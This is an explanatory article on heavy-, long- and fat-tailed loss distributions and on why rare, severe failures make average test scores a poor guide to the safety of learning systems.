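# Fat-tailed and long-tailed distributions, and what rare extreme losses mean for evaluating learning systems

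## Losses, averages and tails

A probability distribution describes how likely a quantity is to take each of its possible values, and its tail covers the extreme ones. For many quantities, such as adult height, the values cluster around a typical one, and no single person is tall enough to noticeably shift the average of a crowd. For wealth and the cost of natural disasters, however, a few enormous cases account for much of the total. Mathematicians call distributions with such tails "heavy-tailed", and many reserve "fat-tailed" for a narrower class.

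Developers of learning systems (programs that acquire their behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules) usually report an average, such as the share of test questions answered correctly. This average is a good guide to the harm a system will do in use if every mistake does roughly the same amount of harm. But if a handful of very rare mistakes do most of the harm, a test of ordinary size will probably contain none of them, and the system will look safer than it is.

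### Putting a number on harm

A loss is a number that measures the harm or cost of one outcome, and a larger number means a worse outcome. The outcome might be one answer from a chatbot, one trip in a driverless car or one day of automated trading. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their failures, allows losses to be measured in several units, including money, hours of outage and the number of people affected. It calculates the expected loss by multiplying the probability that the system fails, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite any safeguards, and the average severity of that harm. An accuracy score measures only the probability of failure.

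Evaluators have to decide what counts as harm, and how they treat inaction matters a good deal. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests AI systems that handle spoken calls and weights their errors by severity. One of the three systems with the lowest weighted risk responded correctly, by the strict standard, in only 9% of cases. It mostly asked for clarification instead of acting. The ranking of the systems hardly depended on the weights of the severity tiers, but it did depend on whether inaction was penalized. Inaction should be penalized because it can cause harm too. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark built on medical consultations, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while a hypothetical adviser who always did nothing risked severe harm in 37%.

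Nobody knows in advance what loss the next case will bring, so probability theory treats the loss as a random quantity, X. Its survival function S gives, for each level x, the probability that the loss exceeds that level:

S(x) = P(X > x).

The function never rises as x grows, and it approaches zero. Different kinds of tail differ in how fast it falls at large x.

### Height and wealth

The mean of a loss, also called its expected value, is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For losses that are never negative, the mean also equals the area under the graph of S(x), so a stretch of the graph barely above zero can add a lot to the mean if it is long enough.

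A quantile is the level that the loss exceeds with a stated probability. The loss exceeds its median half the time and its 95th percentile 5% of the time. The variance is the average squared distance between the loss and its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures spread in the same units as the loss.

For height, the mean, median and 95th percentile are close together. The US National Center for Health Statistics measured 2,690 men aged 20 and over between August 2021 and August 2023. Their mean height was 175.1 cm and their median height was 175.2 cm. The 95th percentile was 187.2 cm, 7% above the median.

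The mean net worth of American families is far above the median. The Federal Reserve's survey for 2025 found a median of $215,900 and a mean of $1.24 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*. The median within the richest tenth of families, which is the 95th percentile of all families, was $3.6 million, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. That is almost 17 times the overall median.

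If a man three metres tall joins a thousand others, their average height rises by about a millimetre, but if a family with $100 billion joins a thousand others, their average wealth rises by about $100 million, while the median barely moves. In the 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks plots the same effect for events of varying impact, where adding one event of size 10,000 raises the mean from about 4 to 14 and leaves the median at 3. Disasters are like wealth in this respect. In *The Long Tail of Disaster*, Downey examines the estimated costs of 125 disasters and notes that the worst are thousands of times bigger than the smaller, more common ones.

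### Two distributions with a typical size

The normal distribution, or bell curve, fits adult heights fairly well. The probability of a value in its tail drops by a larger factor with each additional standard deviation from the mean. A value lies more than two standard deviations above the mean about once in 44 draws, more than three about once in 740, more than four about once in 32,000, and more than five about once in 3.5 million. No value is impossible, but values far from the mean are so improbable that they contribute almost nothing to the average.

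The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, has a slower tail. If its mean is m, then

S(x) = e^(−x/m),

so that each further step of length m divides the probability by about 2.7. A loss of more than ten times the mean turns up about once in 22,000 draws. All such losses together make up only 0.05% of the expected total, so an insurer who forgot about them would still set nearly the right premium.

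### Why testers trust averages

Draws are independent if the result of one does not change the probabilities for the others. According to the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from the same distribution approaches the true mean as the number of draws grows, provided that this mean is finite. Testing relies on this law. If the test cases are independent draws from the situations the system will meet in use, the average loss in the test approaches the average loss in use as the number of test cases grows.

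The number of cases a tester needs to estimate the mean loss depends on how heavy the tail is. When the standard deviation σ is finite, the average of n independent draws typically differs from the mean by about σ/√n. For exponential losses, σ equals the mean, so the average of a thousand draws is usually within a few percent of it. Heavy-tailed losses can require far more draws. Hendrycks plots running averages over some 4,000 observations, in which average height settles quickly but one very rich person can still greatly change average net worth.

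### Same accuracy, same mean, different test results

A small invented example shows what can go wrong. Systems A and B each err on 1% of inputs. Every error of A costs 10. An error of B costs 1, except that one error in 100,000 costs 900,000. B's mean cost per error is then

0.99999 × 1 + 0.00001 × 900,000 = 9.99999,

which is 10 for any practical purpose. Both systems therefore lose 0.1 per input on average. Counting failures cannot separate them either. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes reliability by its number of nines, −log₁₀(1 − p) for a probability of success p, and both systems have exactly two.

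Suppose a tester runs each system on 100,000 inputs and observes a thousand errors from each. The chance that B's thousand errors include none of the enormous ones is 0.99999 to the power 1,000, or about 99%. Each of B's errors then has a loss of 1, and the tester concludes that B is ten times safer than A. In the other 1% of tests, at least one enormous error occurs, which raises B's average loss per error to 901 or more and makes B look at least 90 times worse than A.

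| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with an error | 1% | 1% |
| Median cost of an error | 10 | 1 |
| Mean cost of an error | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the cost of an error | 0 | about 2,850 |
| Average cost in a test with 1,000 errors | 10 | 1 in about 99% of tests, otherwise 901 or more |

No test with a thousand errors can produce an average loss near B's true mean of 10. The tester would need about 69,000 errors, and so nearly seven million inputs, for an even chance of seeing an enormous error. B's survival function for the loss from an error is 1 until x reaches 1, then drops to 0.00001 and stays there until x reaches 900,000. The part of the graph beyond x = 1 contains nine tenths of the area under the curve, and so nine tenths of the expected loss.

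B's losses never exceed 900,000, so its tail is light by the strict mathematical definitions. A test can mislead in this way even when the tail is light, as long as the rare loss is large enough compared with the size of the test. With a heavy tail, losses have no upper limit, so however large the test is, losses larger than any it has sampled remain possible.

The mean is so sensitive to the probability of the enormous error that knowing the error exists does not solve the problem. If it occurred three times in 100,000 errors rather than once, B's mean loss per error would be 28 instead of 10. Hendrycks illustrates this with a lottery that pays $15 with probability 99.9% and otherwise costs the player $10,000. The player gains $4.985 on average, but would lose $15.045 on average if the probability of the large loss rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. A tester would need a great many draws to tell those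 two lotteries apart.

Real evaluations show a milder gap between counting errors and weighing them by severity. Across the 32 automated respondents in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, the rank correlation between accuracy and severity-weighted risk was 0.48, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the systems identically. The rankings differ even though the paper's severity weights come in only a few tiers, none close to B's 900,000. Part of the difference comes from systems that avoid harm by declining to act, so the correlation doesn't directly measure rare disasters.

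### How the concern entered work on AI safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made rare extreme events an explicit research problem for machine learning. It set out an agenda for the field with four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values) and the safety of the wider setting in which people use the models. The first topic under robustness was tail risk and "Black Swans", which are rare, high-impact events that hardly anyone foresees. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that systems should "endure once-in-a-century events".

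One of their examples was the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements, amplified one another's reactions and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. The programs' losses were far from independent. Another example was the stop sign, which a driverless car has to recognise when it is tilted or half hidden, but ignore when it is on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. This difficulty is rather different, since it concerns the variety of situations more than the size of any single loss.

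Hendrycks and colleagues proposed benchmarks that push systems to their breaking points, simulated data that share the structure of real rare events, and test environments in which a system's outputs affect what it encounters next. They also expected future systems to work in larger and more connected settings, where feedback would produce more extreme events than before. The mechanism is plausible, but they offered no measured distribution of losses to support the forecast.

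A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* briefly defined tail risk as a low-probability risk that can carry large consequences. Hendrycks's later textbook has a companion page, *Tail Events and Black Swans*, with a review question that asks students to compare shark attacks with forest fires. A shark usually cannot attack many people at once, so the worst attacks account for a small share of all victims, and it is easy to guess roughly how many people the next one will hurt. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may destroy most of the forest that burns, and a guess about the size of the next fire may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

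The comparison is useful because it shows the mechanism behind extreme losses. A forest fire can grow because each burning tree ignites others, while a shark attack has no such way to grow. Hendrycks writes that thin-tailed distributions have no tail events, which is looser than the mathematics, since a normal distribution gives some probability to arbitrarily extreme values. He presents the contrast as a caricature for teaching, and it works for that purpose. It also suggests asking whether an AI system's mistake stays with one user or can spread.

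Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream AI research still optimises and reports average performance, which can hide rare but severe failures. Even in alignment research, only four of the ten papers in his pilot sample reported worst-case or adversarial results, though ten papers are far too few to establish the true share. Navaie assumes that the risks are fat-tailed. If he is right, a good average is weak evidence of safety. If the harm from a particular system is instead thin-tailed, like that from shark attacks, an ordinary test may be enough, and demanding much more would waste effort. Anyone who relies on a benchmark score as a measure of safety therefore first needs to know when a test average indicates the harm to expect.

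## Heavy-tailed, long-tailed and fat-tailed distributions

How misleading a test average can be depends on how fast the survival function S(x) falls at large x. Probability theory sorts slowly falling tails into four nested classes. All fat-tailed distributions are subexponential, all subexponential distributions are long-tailed, and all long-tailed distributions are heavy-tailed, but none of the converses holds (Corral, 2020, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*).

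Suppose an insurer knows only that a claim exceeds some high level x. The probability that it also exceeds x + 10 is S(x + 10)/S(x), and the probability that it exceeds 2x is S(2x)/S(x). How these ratios change as x grows largely determines how the tail is classified. Two tails can behave alike in the first ratio and quite differently in the second.

### Heavy tails

A loss X is heavy-tailed if

E[e^(λX)] = ∞ for every λ > 0,

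where E stands for the mean. The expression on the left, taken as a function of λ, is the moment generating function. It is an average in which a loss of size x counts as e^(λx), so large losses get enormous weight. A light-tailed loss keeps this average finite for at least some small λ.

The link to the shape of the tail is short. Suppose the average is finite for some λ, and call it M. The loss exceeds x exactly when e^(λX) exceeds e^(λx), and a non-negative quantity with mean M exceeds a level c with probability at most M/c. So

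S(x) ≤ M e^(−λx),

and an exponential curve bounds the tail from above. The argument also works backwards: if some curve Ce^(−μx) bounds the tail, the average is finite for every λ below μ. A heavy tail is therefore one that eventually pokes above every exponential curve, however high the curve starts and however slowly it falls.

The normal distribution is light-tailed, and so is any loss with a maximum. The exponential distribution is a borderline case. When its mean is 1, its moment generating function is 1/(1 − λ) for λ < 1 and infinite for λ ≥ 1.

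The product of two light-tailed quantities can be heavy-tailed. In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman gives the example of multiplying two independent exponential quantities. If each has mean 1, the product exceeds x whenever both factors exceed √x, which happens with probability e^(−√x) × e^(−√x) = e^(−2√x). This falls more slowly than any exponential in x, so the product is heavy-tailed. If the harm from an incident is the number of people affected times the harm to each, the total can have a heavy tail even when neither factor does.

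### Adding a fixed amount

A loss is long-tailed if, for every fixed y > 0,

S(x + y)/S(x) → 1 as x → ∞.

Once a long-tailed loss is large enough, it almost certainly exceeds its current level by any fixed amount you care to name.

The standard example is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe wealth. It has a smallest possible value m and a tail exponent α:

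S(x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m.

For a Pareto distribution with α = 2, a loss above x also exceeds x + 10 with probability (x/(x + 10))², which is 0.25 at x = 10, 0.83 at x = 100 and 0.98 at x = 1,000. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so with mean 1 the probability is e^(−(x+10))/e^(−x) = e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, at every x. For the normal distribution, the probability falls as x increases. A value more than two standard deviations above the mean has a 6% chance of being more than three above it, but a value more than four above has a 0.9% chance of being more than five above.

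Every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed. To stay below an exponential curve, S would have to keep shrinking by some minimum percentage per unit step on average, while in a long tail the percentage lost at each step dwindles to nothing. The converse is false. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, give a counterexample whose graph looks like a staircase:

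S(x) = 2^(−k) for 2^(k−1) ≤ x < 2^k, with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A loss might equal 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. For x ≥ 1, the probability S(x) that this loss exceeds x lies between 1/(2x) and 1/x, so it decays more slowly than any exponential and the tail is heavy. The tail is not long, however, because the ratio S(x + 1)/S(x) does not approach 1. A loss above 2^k − 1 must be at least 2^k, and it exceeds 2^k only half the time, so the ratio is 1/2 at x = 2^k − 1, however large k is.

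The staircase is artificial, but its mean is infinite. A loss can fail to be long-tailed because its tail is irregular, so failing to be long-tailed doesn't imply that the loss is small.

### Doubling

A loss is fat-tailed if

S(x) = ℓ(x) x^(−α) for some α > 0,

where ℓ is a slowly varying function, meaning that ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) → 1 for every t > 0. Constants vary slowly in this sense, and so do logarithms. Mathematicians call the property regular variation. It puts no constraint on S below any given level, however high, and requires only that the tail eventually fall like a power of x.

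An equivalent definition is that S(tx)/S(x) → t^(−α) as x → ∞, for every t > 0. Setting t = 2 gives the doubling test, in which a loss above a very large x exceeds 2x with probability close to 2^(−α). For the Pareto distribution, the probability is exactly 2^(−α) for every x ≥ m. With α = 2, a loss above $1,000 has a one in four chance of exceeding $2,000, and a loss above $1 billion has the same chance of exceeding $2 billion. Wierman calls this scale invariance. Only Pareto distributions have it exactly, and fat-tailed distributions are those that approach it as x grows.

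A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normal, which is roughly what happens when many independent factors multiply together. Doubling a loss adds ln 2 to its logarithm, so applying the doubling test to a loss is the same as applying the adding test to its logarithm. The logarithm of a Pareto loss with m = 1 is exponential, and the adding test gives the same result for an exponential at every level. For a lognormal loss, the logarithm is normal, and the result falls toward zero as the level rises.

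If a lognormal loss has median 1 and its logarithm has standard deviation σ = 1, a loss above 10 also exceeds 20 with probability 0.13. The probability of exceeding twice the threshold falls to 0.006 for losses above 1,000 and to 0.00005 for losses above a million. The distribution still passes the adding test. A loss above 1,000 also exceeds 1,010 with probability 0.93, because going from 1,000 to 1,010 raises the logarithm by only about 0.01. At higher levels, adding 10 raises the logarithm by even less, and this increase shrinks faster than the normal tail thins, so the probability approaches 1. The lognormal is therefore long-tailed but not fat-tailed.

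If σ is large, the decline is so slow that it is hard to notice. Corral reanalysed 72 historical epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths each, which an earlier study had described as extremely fat-tailed. He fitted a lognormal with σ = 3.60, and also a power law with α = 0.34 for epidemics above roughly 33,000 deaths. By the fitted lognormal, an epidemic that kills more than a million people kills more than two million with probability 0.74, and one that kills more than 100 million kills more than 200 million with probability 0.60. The power law gives 0.79 in both cases. Corral found that samples simulated from the lognormal were indistinguishable from the real data. Yet the lognormal has a finite mean and a power law with α = 0.34 has an infinite one. (Neither curve can hold all the way up, since an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive.)

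The definition requires a limit for every factor t because a limit for doubling alone does not establish a fat tail. On the staircase, S(2x) is exactly half of S(x) at every x from 1 upwards, as it would be for a fat tail with α = 1. But S(1.5x)/S(x) keeps switching between 1 and 1/2 as x grows, so it has no limit.

### Eight distributions under both tests

At x = 10, adding 10 and doubling both give 20, so the first column of probabilities below applies to both tests. The next two columns show the tests separately. The stretched Weibull distribution has S(x) = e^(−x^k), where k is between 0 and 1; here k = 1/2. Student's t is a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails, whose tail exponent equals a parameter called the degrees of freedom. A moment of order p is the mean of the pth power of the quantity, so the first moment is the mean, and a finite second moment implies a finite variance.

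| Distribution | Above 20, given above 10 | Above 1,010, given above 1,000 | Above 2,000, given above 1,000 | Finite moments | Narrowest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 100 | 0.89 | cannot arise | cannot arise | all | light-tailed |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | about 4 × 10^(−66) | practically 0 | practically 0 | all | light-tailed |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | practically 0 | all | light-tailed |
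| Stretched Weibull, k = 1/2 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.000002 | all | subexponential |
| Lognormal, median 1, σ = 1 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.006 | all | subexponential |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.125 | orders below 3 | fat-tailed, α = 3 |
| Pareto, m = 1, α = 2 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.25 | orders below 2 | fat-tailed, α = 2 |
| Cauchy, centre 0, scale 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | no mean | fat-tailed, α = 1 |

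In the first column, between 10 and 20, the stretched Weibull looks slightly fatter than the Pareto, and the lognormal is level with Student's t. Someone whose data stopped at 20 could easily rank these tails in the wrong order, because the classes describe what happens in the limit, which no sample reaches.

Some fat-tailed distributions also approach their power-law exponent only far into the tail. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) tabulates how much rarer it is to exceed 2x than to exceed x. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, this factor approaches 2³ = 8 as x grows, but it is only about 5 at x = 2, 6.8 at x = 4 and 7.9 at x = 20. For the normal distribution, the factor is already 720 at x = 2 and about 50 billion at x = 4.

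### What the tail exponent does to the mean

The mean of a non-negative loss is the area under S(x). For a Pareto loss, S(x) equals 1 up to m, which contributes an area of m. Beyond m, the area is

∫ (m/x)^α dx from m to ∞ = m/(α − 1), provided that α > 1.

Adding the two pieces gives

mean = αm/(α − 1).

With m = 1, the mean is 2 at α = 2, 11 at α = 1.1 and 101 at α = 1.01. At α = 1 the area no longer converges. The stretch of the axis from 10 to 100 contributes about 2.3, as does the stretch from 100 to 1,000 and every tenfold stretch after it, so the mean is infinite. It is also infinite for every smaller α.

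Likewise, the variance is finite only if α is greater than 2, because the mean of X² is the area under 2xS(x). In general, a Pareto loss has finite moments of every order below α and no others. The same is true of all fat-tailed losses, except that the moment of order exactly α may be finite or infinite, depending on the slowly varying function. The lognormal and the stretched Weibull have finite moments of every order, even though their moment generating functions are infinite.

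The formula also gives the average size of losses above a given level. Pareto losses above a level x again follow a Pareto distribution, with x in place of m, so their mean is αx/(α − 1). With α = 2, losses above $1 million average $2 million, and losses above $1 billion average $2 billion. If losses are instead exponential with a mean of $1,000, those above any given level exceed it by an average of $1,000.

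A small share of Pareto losses can account for much of the total. The worst fraction p of losses accounts for a fraction p^((α−1)/α) of the total. At α = 2, the worst 1% of losses account for 10% of the total. At α = 1.16, the worst 1% account for about 53% and the worst 20% account for 80%, which is the "80/20 rule". For exponential losses, the worst 1% account for less than 6%.

The Cauchy distribution is symmetric and bell-shaped, but its mean is undefined. Dividing one standard normal variable by another, independent one gives a Cauchy variable, which is occasionally huge because the divisor is close to zero. For large x, S(x) is close to 1/(πx), so α = 1. Because both tails decay this slowly, the positive half of the mean is +∞ and the negative half is −∞, and the two have no defined sum.

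Averaging Cauchy draws achieves nothing. The proof uses the characteristic function,

φ(t) = E[e^(itX)], where i is the square root of −1,

which exists for every distribution and determines it completely. For independent quantities, the characteristic function of the sum is the product of the individual ones. The standard Cauchy has φ(t) = e^(−|t|). Dividing a draw by n replaces t by t/n, so the average of n draws has the characteristic function

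(e^(−|t|/n))^n = e^(−|t|).

This is the function for a single draw, so the average of n draws has the same distribution as one draw. Half of all single draws lie more than 1 away from the centre, and so do half of all averages of a million draws. For the standard normal, φ(t) = e^(−t²/2), and the same steps give e^(−t²/(2n)) for the average, which is the characteristic function of a normal distribution narrower by a factor of √n. The law of large numbers doesn't apply to the first case because it requires a finite mean.

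### One enormous loss or many moderate ones

The subexponential class concerns sums. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent losses with the same distribution. They are subexponential if

P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/S(x) → 2 as x → ∞.

At high levels, the total of two losses is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single loss is. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, explain where the 2 comes from by splitting up the event:

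P(X₁ + X₂ > x) = P(X₁ > x) + P(X₂ > x) − P(both exceed x) + P(neither exceeds x, but their sum does).

The first two terms add up to 2S(x). The third is S(x)², which is negligible compared with 2S(x) when x is large. So the ratio tends to 2 exactly when the last term is negligible too, which means that two moderate losses hardly ever combine to exceed a high threshold. This is the principle of the single big jump, which says that an extreme total is almost always due to one extreme loss. It extends to any fixed number n of losses, with the ratio tending to n instead of 2.

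The table compares Pareto losses with m = 1 and α = 2 to exponential losses with the same mean of 2. It gives the probability that at least one of the two losses exceeded the threshold by itself, given that their total did.

| Total exceeds | Pareto, α = 2 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81% | 18% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

At these thresholds, the ratio in the definition is 2.48, 2.09 and 2.01 for the Pareto losses. For the exponential losses it is 11, 51 and 501, so the exponential distribution is not subexponential.

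Wierman calls the heavy-tailed pattern the catastrophe principle and its light-tailed opposite the conspiracy principle. He imagines asking 50 students for their heights and Instagram follower counts. If the heights add up to an unusually large total, many of the students are probably rather tall, but if the follower counts add up to just over a million, one student is probably a celebrity. His second example is two Weibull losses of mean 1 that total 10. If the tail is heavier than exponential, one loss is probably close to 10 and the other close to 0, while if it is lighter, both are probably close to 5. For exponential losses, every split of the 10 is equally likely.

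Taleb concludes that insurance depends on bad years coming from many claims, and that nobody should write an uncapped contract where a single catastrophe is possible. The cap is sensible, but subexponential claims can still be insurable. Lognormal claims with a small σ are subexponential, for example, yet an insurer can pool them well because a single claim dominates only at totals far larger than any the insurer will see.

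The principle also assumes that the losses are independent. Foss and Richards point to the extreme case in which X₁ and X₂ are always equal. The total then exceeds x whenever each loss exceeds x/2, so there need not be a single big jump. For Pareto losses with m = 1 and α = 2, the total exceeds x with probability 4/x², about twice the probability for independent losses. The principle can still hold when dependence is milder. Foss and Richards prove that it does for a group of lognormal risks that all respond to the same market, provided that each risk also has enough variation of its own. Losses with a strong common cause, such as those of the trading programs in the Flash Crash, may be closer to the extreme case.

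All subexponential distributions are long-tailed. Some long-tailed distributions are not subexponential, but Voitalov and colleagues note that examples are harder to construct than the staircase, and the heavy-tailed distributions in common use are all subexponential. The lognormal and the stretched Weibull are subexponential but not fat-tailed, so every inclusion in the chain is strict. According to *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011), Chistyakov introduced these classes in a 1964 paper to study branching processes, which model populations where each individual leaves a random number of descendants.

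### The same words with other meanings

Few authors use all four names in these senses. Corral calls "fat tail" an unfortunate term because readers confuse it with "long tail" and "heavy tail". Many writers on finance and risk call every heavy tail fat, including the lognormal's. Others reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, which excludes the lognormal and also a Pareto distribution with α = 3. In machine learning, "the long tail" usually refers to the many kinds of input that are each rare, which is a separate idea about how often each kind occurs.

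Taleb uses his own ranking, which avoids the terms "heavy" and "long". His widest class is "thick-tailed", which covers any distribution with a higher kurtosis than the normal. Kurtosis is the mean fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and it equals 3 for the normal distribution. The thick-tailed class includes the subexponential distributions, which in turn include the power laws. He reserves "fat-tailed" for extremely thick tails and power laws, which he thinks are often impossible to tell apart in practice.

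Kurtosis measures something different from how fast a tail falls. The exponential distribution has a kurtosis of 9, so it is thick-tailed in Taleb's usage but light-tailed by the definition above. System B, the invented system with rare, enormous errors, has a kurtosis of about 100,000, although its losses are bounded. Taleb's usage has some merit here, since B's losses are the kind that ruin a test. He is less careful about the subexponential class, counting the exponential distribution as a borderline member although it doesn't satisfy his own formula.

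"Subexponential" is the most confusing of these terms because it has two conflicting meanings. In learning theory and high-dimensional statistics, a quantity is sub-exponential if its tail satisfies S(x) ≤ Ce^(−cx) for some positive constants C and c. For losses, this is the definition of a light tail, which includes the exponential distribution but not the Pareto. A theorem that assumes "sub-exponential losses" may therefore exclude the heavy-tailed losses that an actuary would call subexponential.

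The numbers used to describe tails are as ambiguous as the names. Corral uses "tail index" for 1/α, while Taleb uses it for α itself. A tail index of 0.5 therefore means α = 2 and an infinite variance in Corral's usage, but α = 0.5 and an infinite mean in Taleb's. Researchers who study networks usually quote the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so an exponent of 2.5 in their papers corresponds to α = 1.5.

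Different definitions can also produce what looks like a factual dispute. Earlier work on networks tested whether the number of links per node follows an exact power law above some level, and concluded that such networks are rare. Voitalov and colleagues count any regularly varying distribution as a power law. They found that 49% of the undirected networks in their collection qualified under that definition, using a cut-off for α that they admit is arbitrary. The two sides also used different statistical methods, but much of the difference in their results comes from how they defined a power law.

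Probabilists call a tail heavy if it is heavier than that of every exponential distribution. They chose the exponential as the benchmark partly because heavier tails have no bound of the form M e^(−λx), and statisticians rely on such bounds to guarantee that an average lies close to its mean. The exponential is also the case where the adding test gives the same result at every level.

The drawback of this choice is that the class includes distributions that very rarely produce large values. A lognormal loss with σ = 0.1 is heavy-tailed, yet it exceeds one and a half times its median only about once in 40,000 draws. System B is light-tailed but could bankrupt its owner. To judge how far to trust a test average, an evaluator also needs to know whether the mean and variance are finite, and how large the losses can get over the number of cases the system will handle.

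## Many rare situations versus a few enormous losses

In machine learning, the "long tail" refers to the many situations that each occur rarely, rather than to extreme losses. A driverless car may meet a mattress on the motorway or a horse in a tunnel. Both are rare, but there are so many kinds of rare situation that the car will regularly meet one. How often a situation occurs does not determine how much harm a mistake in it does.

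Word frequencies are the classic example of a long tail of situations. They roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the j-th most common word occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/j. The things a language model can write about have a similar distribution. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a knowledge base of about 1.6 million entities extracted from a model, of which 55.6% occur only once.

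Machine-learning researchers can call data long-tailed even when the mathematical tail is light. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines long-tailed data as atypical examples with extreme values of a random noise term. The noise is sub-Gaussian, so its tail falls at least as fast as a normal distribution's.

Frequency and severity can combine in four ways:

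| | Mistakes cost similar amounts | A few mistakes cost enormously more |
|---|---|---|
| Few kinds of situation | Reading handwritten digits on envelopes | Betting that the price of one share will fall |
| Many kinds, each rare | Naming the animals in wildlife photographs | Running a company's computer network |

A program that bets against a single share can lose an unlimited amount because the price can rise without limit, even though the program deals with only one familiar situation. A program that identifies animals encounters many rare species and poses, but mislabeling even a very rare animal usually does little harm.

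### When rare situations produce a fat tail

A long tail of situations produces a fat tail of losses if the rarer situations are sufficiently more harmful. Suppose that the kinds of situation are numbered from most to least common, and that the j-th kind occurs with probability Cj^(−s) and always causes a loss of j^b. Here s > 1, b > 0, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The loss exceeds x when j^b is greater than x, which means that j is greater than x^(1/b). So S(x) is the total probability of all kinds beyond number k = x^(1/b). An integral approximates this sum:

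C × ∫ t^(−s) dt from k to ∞ = C k^(1−s)/(s − 1).

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, use the same estimate for the total frequency of rare features. Substituting x^(1/b) for k gives

S(x) ≈ C/(s − 1) × x^(−(s−1)/b).

The losses are therefore fat-tailed with α = (s − 1)/b. The tail is fatter when frequencies fall more slowly or when losses grow faster with rarity.

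When s = 2, C = 6/π² ≈ 0.61 and α = 1/b. The rows of the following table use the same situation frequencies and differ only in their losses.

| Loss from the j-th kind | α | Loss above 10 | Loss above 100 | Loss above 1,000 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every kind | no fat tail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| j^0.5 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.00006 | 0.0000006 | 1.59 |
| j | 1 | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | infinite |
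| j, but at most 1,000 | no fat tail | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0 | 5.2 |

For b = 0.5, the mean is C times the sum of j^(−1.5), which is finite, although the variance is infinite. For b = 1, the mean is C times the sum of 1/j, which is infinite. Capping the loss makes S(x) zero from the cap onwards, which removes the fat tail however many rare situations there are. With b = 1, raising the cap from 1,000 to a million raises the mean only from 5.2 to 9.4.

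The argument assumes that harm grows with rarity, but nothing guarantees this. A heavy tail of losses also doesn't require many rare situations. If the j-th kind of situation has probability 2^(−j) and causes a loss of 2^(j−1), the losses follow the staircase distribution from the previous section. The ten most common kinds then make up 99.9% of cases, but the mean loss is infinite.

### Why rare cases call for memorisation

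Most research on the long tail in machine learning counts every error as a loss of 1. The tail still matters under this measure because systems make more errors on rare inputs. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner cannot reach the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data without memorising single examples.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Some subpopulations are common and many are rare, and the learning algorithm isn't given in advance which are which. It may be unable to label a subpopulation correctly without a training example from it.

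In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. If the label of such a singleton can't be predicted from the rest of the data, the learner can fit it only by memorising it. Doing so improves the learner's answers on about one in n future inputs if the subpopulation's frequency is around 1/n, but gains almost nothing if the subpopulation is far rarer. With only one example, the learner can't tell which case applies, so it has to memorise the useless singletons to be sure of getting the useful ones.

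Feldman measures memorisation by comparing training with and without an example. The score is the probability that the model predicts the example's recorded label after training on the full set, minus the same probability when that example is left out. A score near 1 means that the model almost always predicts the label if the example was in its training set and almost never does otherwise.

The main theorem puts a price on failing to fit singletons. In the simplest version, where each subpopulation is a single point and all labels are correct,

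expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong,

τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)].

Here p is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E averages over the frequencies it might have. A subpopulation with frequency p appears exactly once among n examples with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). So τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared once. A model that gets one of them wrong will, on average, err on a fraction τ₁ of future inputs.

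Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common classes, a model that guesses on the singletons gets 90% of them wrong. This adds about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, to the 15% error rate that no learner could avoid.

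The argument depends on enough subpopulations having frequencies around 1/n. Feldman shows that if every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than that, a learner can ignore the singletons with almost no increase in error. Even when some labels are wrong, memorising a singleton's label is still the best policy as long as that label is more likely to be correct than any other.

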